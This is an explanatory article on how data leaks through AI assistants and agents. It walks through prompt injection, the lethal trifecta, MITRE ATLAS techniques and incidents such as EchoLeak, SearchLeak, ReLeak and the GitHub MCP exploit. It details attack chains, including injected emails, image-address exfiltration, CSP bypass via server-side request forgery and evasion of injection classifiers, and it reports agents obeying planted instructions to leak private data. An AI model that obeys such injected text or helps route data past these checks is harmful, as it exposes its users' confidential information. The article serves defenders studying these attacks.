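# Data exfiltration through AI components, inference APIs and service accounts

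## What does it mean for data to leave through an AI system?

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of the environment where its owner intends to keep it. In its older forms, malware copies a file server or an employee emails a customer list to a private address. AI assistants have added new paths because companies now connect language models to mailboxes, document stores and customer databases, and let those models send messages, fetch web pages and run code. An outsider who can influence such a model, or who obtains the credentials it uses, may be able to move data out without breaking into the network that stores it.

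Nothing in the definition requires a thief. A support chatbot that shows one customer another customer's order has also moved data out.

### The parts, and the path between them

An *AI component* is any part of a system that runs or calls a model. An invented example is a mail assistant that an employee called Dana can ask to summarise the morning's messages or find an old invoice. The assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's *context* is all the input it has when it produces its next output: the vendor's standing instructions, Dana's request, the messages, and the results of any earlier steps.

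The model needs tools to do anything beyond writing. A *tool call* is a structured request by the model that other software executes. The mail assistant has one tool that searches Dana's mailbox and another that loads a web address. The assistant counts as an *agent* because the model chooses and carries out its own actions over several steps.

The surrounding software reaches the model through an *inference API*, the network interface that carries inputs to a model and returns its outputs. The search tool needs permission to open the mailbox, so the mail provider has issued an *OAuth token*, a credential that lets one application act in another within stated permissions and without the user's password. Software can also have its own identities, called *service accounts*. The assistant's nightly indexing job might run under a service account that can read every mailbox in the company.

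Exfiltrated data starts in a private source, such as the mailbox, and passes either into the model's context or to someone who holds a credential. It leaves through an *outbound channel*, which is any path by which data can reach a party outside the environment. The assistant's web tool is one such channel, and the mail provider's own interface is another for anyone who has the token. The route matters for defence because checks around the agent apply only to data that passes through the model's context. A thief who fetches data with a credential bypasses both the model and those checks.

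### Three causes

Dana's assistant could lose the same piece of data, say the price in a contract, for quite different reasons.

In *prompt injection*, a model reads content with hidden instructions and follows them against its user's interest. The instructions might come in a message from a stranger.

Or a thief might copy the OAuth token from the vendor's servers and read the mailbox from another machine, without having to manipulate a model. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, explains that agents are a good place to look for credentials because they need keys and tokens to reach databases and other services, and developers often leave these in poorly protected configuration files for convenience. This caused the Salesloft Drift theft of 2025, in which attackers used tokens from an AI chat product to copy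 its customers' records.

The third possibility involves no attacker. Dana asks the assistant to answer a supplier, the model searches the mailbox for background, and the reply quotes the highest price Dana's company is willing to pay. A related mistake happens earlier, when somebody loads internal documents into an assistant's search index without noticing that a few contain passwords. Attackers can exploit this mistake, and MITRE lists harvesting such passwords as a separate technique.

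These causes need different remedies. An attacker can still use a stolen token however well the model resists prompt injection, and revoking the token will not stop the model from quoting the wrong document to a supplier.

The boundaries are not always clear. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison discussed an attack on a coding agent. A reader then pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved. Willison accepted the correction and reclassified the incident as a "confused environment" attack. A defence that looks only for hostile instructions would miss such an attack.

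### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of the command language can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

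Language models have no equivalent. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for the next token given all the earlier ones:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The vendor's instructions, Dana's request and the stranger's message are all part of the same token sequence $x_1, \dots, x_t$. A developer can put markers around the stranger's message to label it as untrusted, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. Their effect on the output depends on the model's training, and nothing outside the model enforces the label.

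The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took up this comparison in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the main lines of research on a fix: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise real instructions over data that resembles instructions, and marking for the model which text is data. The NCSC objects that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

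These methods are still useful because they can make a successful attack less likely, but attackers can try again. Willison points out that a model may respond differently on each run and that a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways, and he is scathing about products that advertise catching 95% of attacks. If each hostile message independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ messages succeeds is $1 - 0.95^n$, which passes one half at $n = 14$. An attacker can easily send fourteen emails. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from failures should do better than this, and one who keeps sending the same blocked message will do worse.

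ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. This doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart, but for defenders choosing controls now, it is safer to assume that some injections will succeed.

### The confused deputy

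Getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions is dangerous mainly because the model has authority that the attacker lacks. Computer security has an older name, the *confused deputy*, for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

Suppose a shared compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, has permission to write to the company's billing file. A user who has no access to that file tells the compiler to write its error messages there, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler was allowed to write to the file, and the user was allowed to run the compiler. The fault is that the compiler used its own permissions to carry out the request when it should have used the user's.

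In ordinary software, a programmer can fix this by checking whether the person behind each request is allowed to make it. With an agent, it is much harder to tell who is behind a request. When the mail assistant calls its search tool, the call looks the same whether Dana's question or a sentence in a stranger's email prompted it. This is why the NCSC uses the phrase "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, reporting on the same guidance, notes that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models.

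How much data an attacker can reach through an agent depends on the agent's permissions. If the assistant works only with Dana's permissions, an injected instruction can reach at most what Dana can reach. Many companies give their agents broader access. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* warns that an agent may have access to tools and data that its users cannot open directly, so even a legitimate employee can use it to get at forbidden files. An attacker who could direct the indexing job would be able to read every mailbox, because the job's service account has access to all of them.

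The NCSC assumes the confusion cannot be fixed, so it advises reducing both the chance of an attack and the harm an attack can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the conclusion that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

### The lethal trifecta, worked through

Which agents can an injected instruction turn into a leak? Willison answers with a test that needs no knowledge of the model. An agent is in danger if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. Dana's mail assistant has all of it, since it can search the mailbox, it reads messages from strangers, and it can load a web address. An attack would go like this:

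1. An outsider sends Dana what looks like a routine delivery query. Further down, the message asks any assistant reading it to look up the price in a certain contract, and then to load a page on the outsider's server with the price added to the end of the web address.
2. Next morning Dana asks for a summary of the new mail, and the software puts the outsider's message into the context along with the rest.
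3. The model produces a tool call that searches the mailbox. The search runs with Dana's permissions, succeeds, and brings the price into the context.
4. The model produces a second tool call, for the outsider's address with the price attached. The software sends the request. The server may return a blank page or nothing at all, because by then it has received the address, and the address contains the price.
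5. Dana gets a normal summary of the morning's mail.

Each tool worked as designed. People tend to overlook the fourth step, where loading a page sounds like reading but also sends information. The attack is *zero-click*, meaning it requires only that the victim use the product normally. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was also zero-click.

Now remove the capabilities one at a time.

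Without **untrusted content**, the assistant opens mail only from colleagues. The outsider's message stays in the inbox for Dana to read, but the model never receives it, so nothing prompts a search for the price. This works only if the exclusion covers everything that enters the context, including a stranger's text forwarded by a colleague. The protection also has to last beyond the turn in which untrusted text arrives. Some agents block certain tools only during that turn, and MITRE describes how attackers get around this with instructions that take effect at the user's next request.

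Without access to **private data**, the assistant sees only a single message and has no search tool. The model may well follow the outsider's instructions and load the address, but it has almost nothing to attach. The outsider learns that an assistant opened the message, and perhaps how Dana phrased the request.

Without **external communication**, the model can find the price but cannot send it anywhere. At worst, the price appears in a summary on Dana's own screen, where it is out of place but not exposed. This holds only if every outbound channel is closed, including those that are not on the list of tools. Willison includes images that load automatically and links that a user might click. If Dana's mail program fetches images that appear in the summary, the model can still send data out after the web tool is removed.

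Breaking any one of the three prevents this theft, but not every other harm. An assistant with no route to the outside can still give Dana a false summary or, if it has a tool for it, delete messages.

Vendors usually stop these attacks by closing the outbound channel. Willison lists seventeen reported attacks of this type between April 2023 and June 2025, on products that include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually in this way. This fix takes less away from users than the alternatives. A mail assistant that cannot search mail, or cannot read messages from strangers, loses most of its usefulness, but many users would hardly notice if it stopped loading arbitrary web pages.

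However, a vendor can only fix the combinations of tools it ships. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, makes it easy for users to assemble their own. A mailbox tool from one supplier and a web tool from another may each pass a security review but become dangerous when someone connects both to one agent. Sometimes a single tool creates the same danger. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, access private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

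The trifecta is a test for injection and should not be used as a general safety check. A thief with Dana's OAuth token can steal data without untrusted content or a web tool, and an assistant that has passed the test can still send a supplier the wrong figure by mistake.

### How MITRE names and grades the routes

MITRE ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate aim. The July 2026 release has sixteen tactics and lists six techniques under Exfiltration.

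| Technique | How the data leaves | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Response Rendering | The user's program displays the model's answer and fetches an image whose address carries the data | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | A tool call carries the data in its parameters, for example to an inbox, a document or a server | Realized |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Queries to the model draw out training data or a working copy of the model | Realized |
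| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Ordinary methods of network theft | Realized |
| LLM Data Leakage | Crafted prompts get the model to reveal sensitive information | Demonstrated |
| Extract LLM System Prompt | The attacker obtains the model's standing instructions | Feasible |

The attack on Dana belongs under agent tool invocation. MITRE describes that technique in terms of tools that can write, but loading a page also counts, because MITRE files under the technique an experiment in which researchers got Grok and Microsoft Copilot to fetch an address that contained a victim's data. If the price had left in the address of an image in Dana's summary, the technique would be response rendering. Copying the mailbox with a stolen token would fall under cyber means, and using the token would be a separate, earlier step.

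The grades record how strong the evidence for each technique is. MITRE introduced them in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). *Feasible* means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a practice attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS needs the grades because it accepts laboratory results, whereas ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional networks, accepts only techniques that real adversaries have been seen using (MITRE, *Contribute*). ATLAS also changes quickly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it has moved to monthly releases.

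A grade can suggest more or less real-world use than there has been. The inference API has the top grade, Realized, but of its three sub-techniques only copying a model has that grade. Determining whether a given record was in the training data and reconstructing such records are both still graded Feasible. MITRE grades the use of stolen application tokens as only Demonstrated, although the Drift thieves used such tokens. A middling grade is therefore weak evidence that criminals have not used a technique, and no grade measures how often an attack occurs.

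Two MITRE entries that bear directly on Dana's assistant also seem mismatched. MITRE grades theft through agent tools as Realized but indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive inside other content, as only Demonstrated. This may be partly because attackers can corrupt the tool without manipulating the model. MITRE gives the example of a mail tool that sends each message as requested while its code secretly adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. It grades this kind of tampering as Realized.

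## How can displaying an answer send data out?

The mail assistant's summary reaches Dana's browser as text, and the browser turns parts of that text into headings, links and pictures. To display a picture, the browser sends a web request to fetch it, even if the assistant has no web tool.

### Why loading an image sends data

Assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which a few punctuation marks stand for a heading, a link or an image. A Markdown image consists of a label and a web address, and the picture itself sits on whatever server the address names. Suppose the stranger's email gets the model to end Dana's summary with an image, whose address starts with the name of the stranger's server and ends with the contract price. Dana's browser then treats it like any other image:

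1. It connects to the server named at the front of the address.
2. It sends that server the rest of the address, which identifies the file it wants. The price is in there.
3. The server writes the request to its log, as web servers normally do, and returns a picture or an error.

The stranger reads the price in the log. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the request from eavesdroppers along the way, and the stranger's server is the intended recipient. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* demonstrates the attack on Microsoft's Copilot Chat, where an API key (a password for software) reached an outside server even though no picture appeared in the chat. Microsoft closed the report in November 2025 without a fix, saying that the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably and triggered warnings.

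A link can hold data in its address in the same way, but the browser sends nothing until somebody clicks it. Attackers therefore prefer images, which the browser loads automatically, making the attack zero-click.

A web address is too short to hold a mailbox, but it can hold a password, a price or a link to a larger file. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could leak data even if the user was allowed to see it, because they could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened them. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who received one in an image address could fetch the whole file. Willison does not mention a fix.

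### Previews in chat apps

When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app fetches the linked page to show a preview with a title, description and thumbnail. To do this, it makes the same kind of request as a click would. These previews did little harm when people wrote the messages, but many people now talk to their agents through these apps, which also preview links in the agents' replies.

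PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes an attack in which a prompt injection gets the agent to put private data into a link in its reply. The app sends the data out by requesting the link's address as soon as the reply appears, perhaps before the user has read it. The request may well come from the chat company's servers, in which case a firewall monitoring the user's laptop would not detect it.

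PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through messaging apps, was vulnerable to this attack with its default Telegram settings. Turning off link previews in OpenClaw's configuration stopped the leak when PromptArmor repeated the test. The vulnerability depends on the combination of agent and app, so a company has to test each pairing it uses. PromptArmor wants chat apps to offer a link preview setting for each channel, so that a company could keep previews among colleagues and turn them off where an agent posts.

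### EchoLeak and the four defences it passed

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has had these leaks even after repeated fixes. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and puts whatever looks relevant into the model's context. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The search covers mail from outside the company, so a stranger can get text into the context by sending an email.

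Researchers at the security company Aim found a way to exploit this in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. They published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

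The email first had to turn up in Copilot's search. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the method on the assumption that Copilot searches as many RAG systems do. Such a system converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings lie closest to that of the question. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

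$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A short email about one subject matches only questions near that subject, so Aim's researchers wrote a long email that the system would cut into passages. They headed each part with a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions underneath. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

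Microsoft's first defence was a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them from reaching Copilot. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might help, but people routinely send work emails asking someone to look something up, so a classifier strict enough to stop this attack might also block many legitimate emails.

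The second defence removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. In Markdown, a link's address can directly follow its label, or the label can refer to an address given elsewhere in the text. Microsoft's filter removed only links written the first way. Images written the second way also got through, so the attack no longer needed a click.

The browser can still block the request if the website uses a *Content Security Policy* (CSP), a set of rules sent with a page that lists the servers from which the page may load each kind of resource. Before loading an image, the browser checks its address against the list for images and sends no request if the server isn't on it. The site's operator sets the rules and the browser enforces them, so an attacker who controls the model's answer cannot change them. CSP is an egress control, and unlike the classifier, it doesn't have to judge whether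 text is malicious.

Copilot's list of permitted image sources had about thirty entries, mostly Microsoft services, and some covered whole families of sites, such as every SharePoint address. The attacker's server was not on the list, so Aim's researchers looked for a permitted service that would pass a request on. They found a SharePoint function that fetched content from an outside address, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A function of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, did the same without an invitation. The final version of the attack used an image address that pointed to Teams and contained a second address, that of the attacker's server with the stolen data attached. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and the Teams server then contacted the attacker's server.

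*Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) means tricking a server into sending a request that an outsider chose. The flaw is much older than language models. Attackers often use it to reach a company's internal systems, which its server can open and outsiders can't. Here the server was useful because it could send data out. CSP can't prevent that, because it controls what the browser requests and has no effect on what a permitted server does afterwards.

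The last defence was that Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have led the user to the strange email. The email contained an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot didn't cite it. Even if it had, the citation would only have helped the victim discover the theft afterwards.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages and files it had just retrieved. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented it. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first real-world zero-click exploit of its kind in a production system. "Real-world" refers to the product, since nobody has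 reported a theft.

Ravia thinks "prompt injection" is too broad a term to build defences on and proposes *LLM scope violation* for cases where untrusted text directs a model to trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to how programmers singled out the stack overflow from the wide family of memory bugs called buffer overflows, which let them build a protection specific to it. On this view, an email from outside the company should not be able to refer to data from inside it. But legitimate emails do this constantly. A customer who asks when an order will ship wants the reader to consult internal records, and this does no harm unless the answer goes to the wrong person. A guardrail based on scope would therefore also have to consider where the data goes next. Aim developed such a guardrail, so it has some interest in the new category.

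### SearchLeak and the prompt inside a link

EchoLeak needed an email in the victim's mailbox. Varonis, a data security company, found that a link could carry the prompt instead. Its first attack of this type, Reprompt, worked on the consumer product Copilot Personal. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link, which opened Copilot and ran the attacker's prompt. The attacker's server then sent further commands, and the theft could continue after the victim had closed the chat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The flaw was reported to Microsoft in August 2025 and patched in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

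By June 2026 Varonis had exploited the same opening in Copilot's search for businesses, which is supposed to have stronger guardrails. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses, which Microsoft has since fixed (CVE-2026-42824).

The search page, like many others, accepted a query in its web address. Copilot treated this query as instructions, so the attacker could write a link that, when clicked, made Copilot search the victim's mail and put an email's title into an image address. Anti-phishing tools were unlikely to block the link because it led to a real Microsoft site. Keeping strangers' emails out of Copilot's context would not have prevented this, because the untrusted text was in the link.

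Even an email's title can help an attacker, because services often put login codes there. Someone who knows the victim's password for another service can start a login, wait for the code to arrive by email and have Copilot send it out.

Microsoft had anticipated dangerous output and built a *sanitizer*, software that removes or disarms the active parts of a text before a browser can act on them. The sanitizer wrapped Copilot's answer in a marker that tells the browser to show everything as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. Copilot streams its answers, showing words as the model produces them, so the browser requested and displayed the image while the model was still writing. By the time the sanitizer turned the image into harmless text, the request had already been sent. Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes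 finishes first.

Copilot's CSP still blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that fetches a picture from a given address and searches for similar ones. Varonis gave this feature an address that pointed to an outside server and contained the email's title. This was server-side request forgery again, with Bing making the request as Teams had in EchoLeak. Bing had been on the list of permitted image servers that Aim published in 2025.

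Varonis stresses that the attack needed every weakness in the chain, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. This also means that each weakness could look minor to the team responsible for it. Sources disagree even about the severity of the whole chain. Varonis reports that Microsoft rated it critical, the top label. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim has to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no user interaction, which doesn't fit the attack Varonis describes.

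Varonis published another Copilot attack, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), in August 2026. It combined malicious links with memory poisoning, which plants text in the information an assistant keeps between conversations. Microsoft fixed this one on its servers too, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

### ReLeak's three exits

The EchoLeak team now works as Cato AI Labs because the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel one year after EchoLeak.

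All three attacks began with an email that the victim never had to open, but they differed in how they sent the data out. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question and followed the instructions inside. Microsoft's injection classifier failed again for much the same reason. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot would not carry out blunt commands but accepted instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

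| Exit | What contacted the attacker's server | Catalogue number | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | Bing, after the browser loaded the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Generated file | Microsoft's background file processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Executed code | Code running in Copilot's interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Faisal (2026) gives the date of each fix in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* and adds that customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the changes on its own servers.

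*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) points out that the **image** exit was close to SearchLeak's, but used an email instead of a link and no longer required the victim to click. Cato reported it after Varonis had announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Either Microsoft's earlier fix had left Bing able to relay data, or Cato had found another way to make it do so. Microsoft took at least 87 days from the report to close this exit.

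The **generated file** could send data out without being displayed. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document in OneDrive or SharePoint. The injected instructions made Copilot include a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and they requested the address while doing so. Antipov reports that in Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A chat app's preview has a similar effect, but here the user may not know there is a file to open. A browser's CSP can't block the request because the browser isn't involved in it.

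The most direct way to send data out was through **executed code**. Copilot can write and run Python programs in a sandbox, and the researchers got one of these programs to send data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft promises in its documentation that such sandboxes have no network traffic in either direction. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those products.

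Cato's researchers directed AI agents that did part of the search. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. An attacker with similar agents could make repeated attempts against a classifier with much less effort.

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict on the year since EchoLeak: "too little progress has been made." Cato sells security products, so it has a reason to say this. Its results support the complaint about the classifier, which missed both the 2025 email and the 2026 ones. The complaint is weaker for repairs, because Microsoft closed every Copilot chain that Aim and Cato disclosed, and did so before the details became public. Cato said it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. This is weaker than the statement Ravia attributes to Microsoft about EchoLeak, because Microsoft can examine its server records and an outside research team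 can't.

### How well the display-side fixes work

The simplest fix is to block external images. Google does this in its Gemini assistant, and Checkmarx quotes the company's explanation that a sanitizer finds image addresses outside Google and does not render them. The browser then has no external image to load, however the injection is worded. Users lose little, because most answers don't need images from unknown servers.

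Links are harder to give up. In October 2025, Checkmarx reported to Google that Gemini's answers could still send data out through a link if the user clicked it. Google closed the report within four days as infeasible to fix. Gemini removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service has flagged as malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain that the service has not flagged. Requiring a click makes the theft less certain, but it gives little protection if the user copies the answer into a chat with link previews switched on, because the chat app will request the link without a click.

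A product that still displays some images needs to sanitize its output before the browser acts on it. Varonis recommends doing this at render time, which would have prevented the race in SearchLeak. With streamed answers, the software can check each image or link before adding it to the page, instead of waiting for the full text. EchoLeak shows that the check must also cover every notation for images and links. Inspecting the page elements that the Markdown produces is safer than inspecting the Markdown itself, because an image becomes the same kind of element however the model wrote it. The software doesn't have to guess whether an instruction was malicious, so an attacker can't evade these checks by rewording the email.

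Varonis suggests reviewing every domain the CSP permits and treating any that fetches URLs on request as a possible exfiltration route. This would have ruled out the Teams and Bing functions, but it is laborious for a company as large as Microsoft. A permitted domain may host many functions, and a new function can create another route without any change to the list. A narrower policy is easier to maintain. If an assistant needs only its own icons, the operator can permit one server that serves only fixed files. Companies can write such a policy for assistants they build, but for Copilot they depend on Microsoft's.

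Fully securing the display would still have left two of ReLeak's exfiltration routes open. Background file-processing services and chat apps that build previews would each need their own rule against fetching addresses written by a model. OpenAI applies this kind of rule to its agents by checking whether an exact address was already public before loading it automatically. Code that runs in a sandbox needs an effective network block.

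## How can an agent's tools carry data out?

An agent that can send email or load web pages can leak data without involving the user's browser. It can put the data into a tool call, and the software that runs the tool will deliver it.

### What happens in a tool call

MCP gives models and the software that runs their tools a common format. A *server*, in MCP's vocabulary, is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the part of the user's application that connects the model to servers. They may run on one laptop or belong to different companies. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lays out the exchange. For a mail tool it would go like this:

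1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool expects. A mail tool might expect a recipient, a subject and a body.
2. The client puts these definitions into the model's context, along with the user's request and everything else.
3. The model writes a structured output that names the tool and gives a value for each input. These values are the call's *arguments*.
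4. The client passes the name and the arguments to the server, whose code sends the message.
5. The server returns a result, the client adds it to the context, and the model decides what to do next.

Private data enters the call at step 3. The model generates arguments as it generates any other text, from everything in its context, so a contract price from one email can end up in the body of another. Software can use the schema to check that the body is text and the recipient is a valid email address, but an email that sends a stolen price to an attacker passes both checks.

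The MCP specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before each call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", and that users always be able to refuse the call. Neither is required, so an application can implement MCP correctly and still run every call without asking.

### Which tools can leak

Almost any tool that connects to anything outside the agent's own machine can carry data out, though the leak is more obvious with some tools than others.

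| What the tool does | Examples | How an outsider gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sends or publishes | Email, public comment, document shared with a named person | Reads the message or post |
| Requests something from outside | Page fetch, search query | Reads the address or query in the server's log |
| Saves data where outsiders have access | Ticket that a customer can open, file in a folder shared with a supplier | Opens it later |

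A search query normally goes to a search provider, so an attacker receives it only if they run the search service. Data theft through a shared folder is hard to spot from network traffic, because the agent contacts only the company's own storage and an outsider collects the file through an ordinary login.

MCP servers can label a tool "read-only", which means that it doesn't change anything in its environment. A March post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a client might run such a tool without asking the user if it trusts the server. But a tool that only fetches web pages is also read-only, and it can still send a password to a stranger, so the label is a poor guide to which calls are safe to approve automatically. The "open-world" label, which marks tools that interact with outside parties, is closer to what a defender needs.

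The labels are also only hints. A dishonest server can label a destructive tool read-only, and many honest servers supply no labels. The specification tells clients to assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, but according to the post, clients vary in how strictly they do this. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### A public issue and a private repository

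The GitHub attack that Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta needed only tools that write openly. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates it on an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and the researchers filed one disguised as a suggestion to add information about the author. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, looked through the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request on the public one, exposing the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

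Nobody had tampered with the tools. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because users want it to read issues, read private code and open pull requests. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits each session to one repository. Software outside the model compares the repository named in each call with the one named earlier, and blocks the call if they differ. This would have stopped the demonstration even though the model had followed the attacker's suggestion. But it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between two of its owner's projects. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but an owner can get a similar effect by issuing a token that gives access to only one repository.

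GitHub has since added several protections. In August, GitHub (2025) began checking for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories, and blocking those it detects. That check would not catch private details such as a salary or a plan to move house. In December, GitHub (2025) turned on filters that remove invisible characters and hidden text from issues before the model reads them, but they do not remove requests written in visible text.

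The December release also included an optional Lockdown mode, which withholds issues and comments on public repositories if their author has no permission to change the code. Lockdown would have kept the Pac-Man issue away from Claude, but it is awkward for the many projects that want an agent to sort through bug reports from strangers. It also depends on getting each author's permissions right. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in servers with several users, where the software stored the result of a permission check made for one user and reused it for another. A wrong result could let an outsider's text through to the model.

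GitHub's own agents have had the same problem. Agentic Workflows, which GitHub launched in 2026, runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an attack by the security company Noma on a workflow that started whenever somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue, could read the organisation's other repositories, and replied in a public comment. By writing an issue, an outsider could make the agent post the contents of a private file in that comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma's researchers got past them by introducing the request with a linking word. One reader suggested that the word made the request look like part of the current task rather than a new instruction.

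In July 2026, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub had not documented the flaw and that, according to the researchers, no code change could fix it. An organisation can still remove the danger to itself by denying private repository access to any workflow that reads strangers' issues.

People are also trying such attacks outside demonstrations. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. Some hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which doesn't appear in a browser but is in the raw text a model reads. Microsoft advises treating any workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it can also reach secrets, read files or communicate externally.

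### A customer-service agent that answered the wrong people

Email agents are even easier to attack, because anyone can write to them. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* attacks a copy of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents. Microsoft had promoted the original as a showcase. The agent started work whenever a message arrived in its inbox, regardless of the sender.

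Zenity's researchers got the agent to leak data without any employee having to do anything. They first emailed the agent to ask about itself, and it replied with the names of its files and tools. Using those names in later messages, they got it to send back an entire file of account owners, then to query Salesforce, the database where many companies keep their customer records, and reply with dozens of full records. The copy held little data, but Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time.

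Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, after which the original messages stopped working. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix was mainly a classifier for prompt injections, and Zenity warns that attackers can find other wordings.

Two restrictions outside the model would have been more robust. The first, which Zenity recommends, is to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent, although a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from unknown senders. The second is to limit the agent's mail tool to a fixed list of internal recipients. The agent's job was to forward customers' requests to the right representative, so this would have been possible if it didn't need to write to customers. An injected instruction could then at most have sent the records to someone inside the company.

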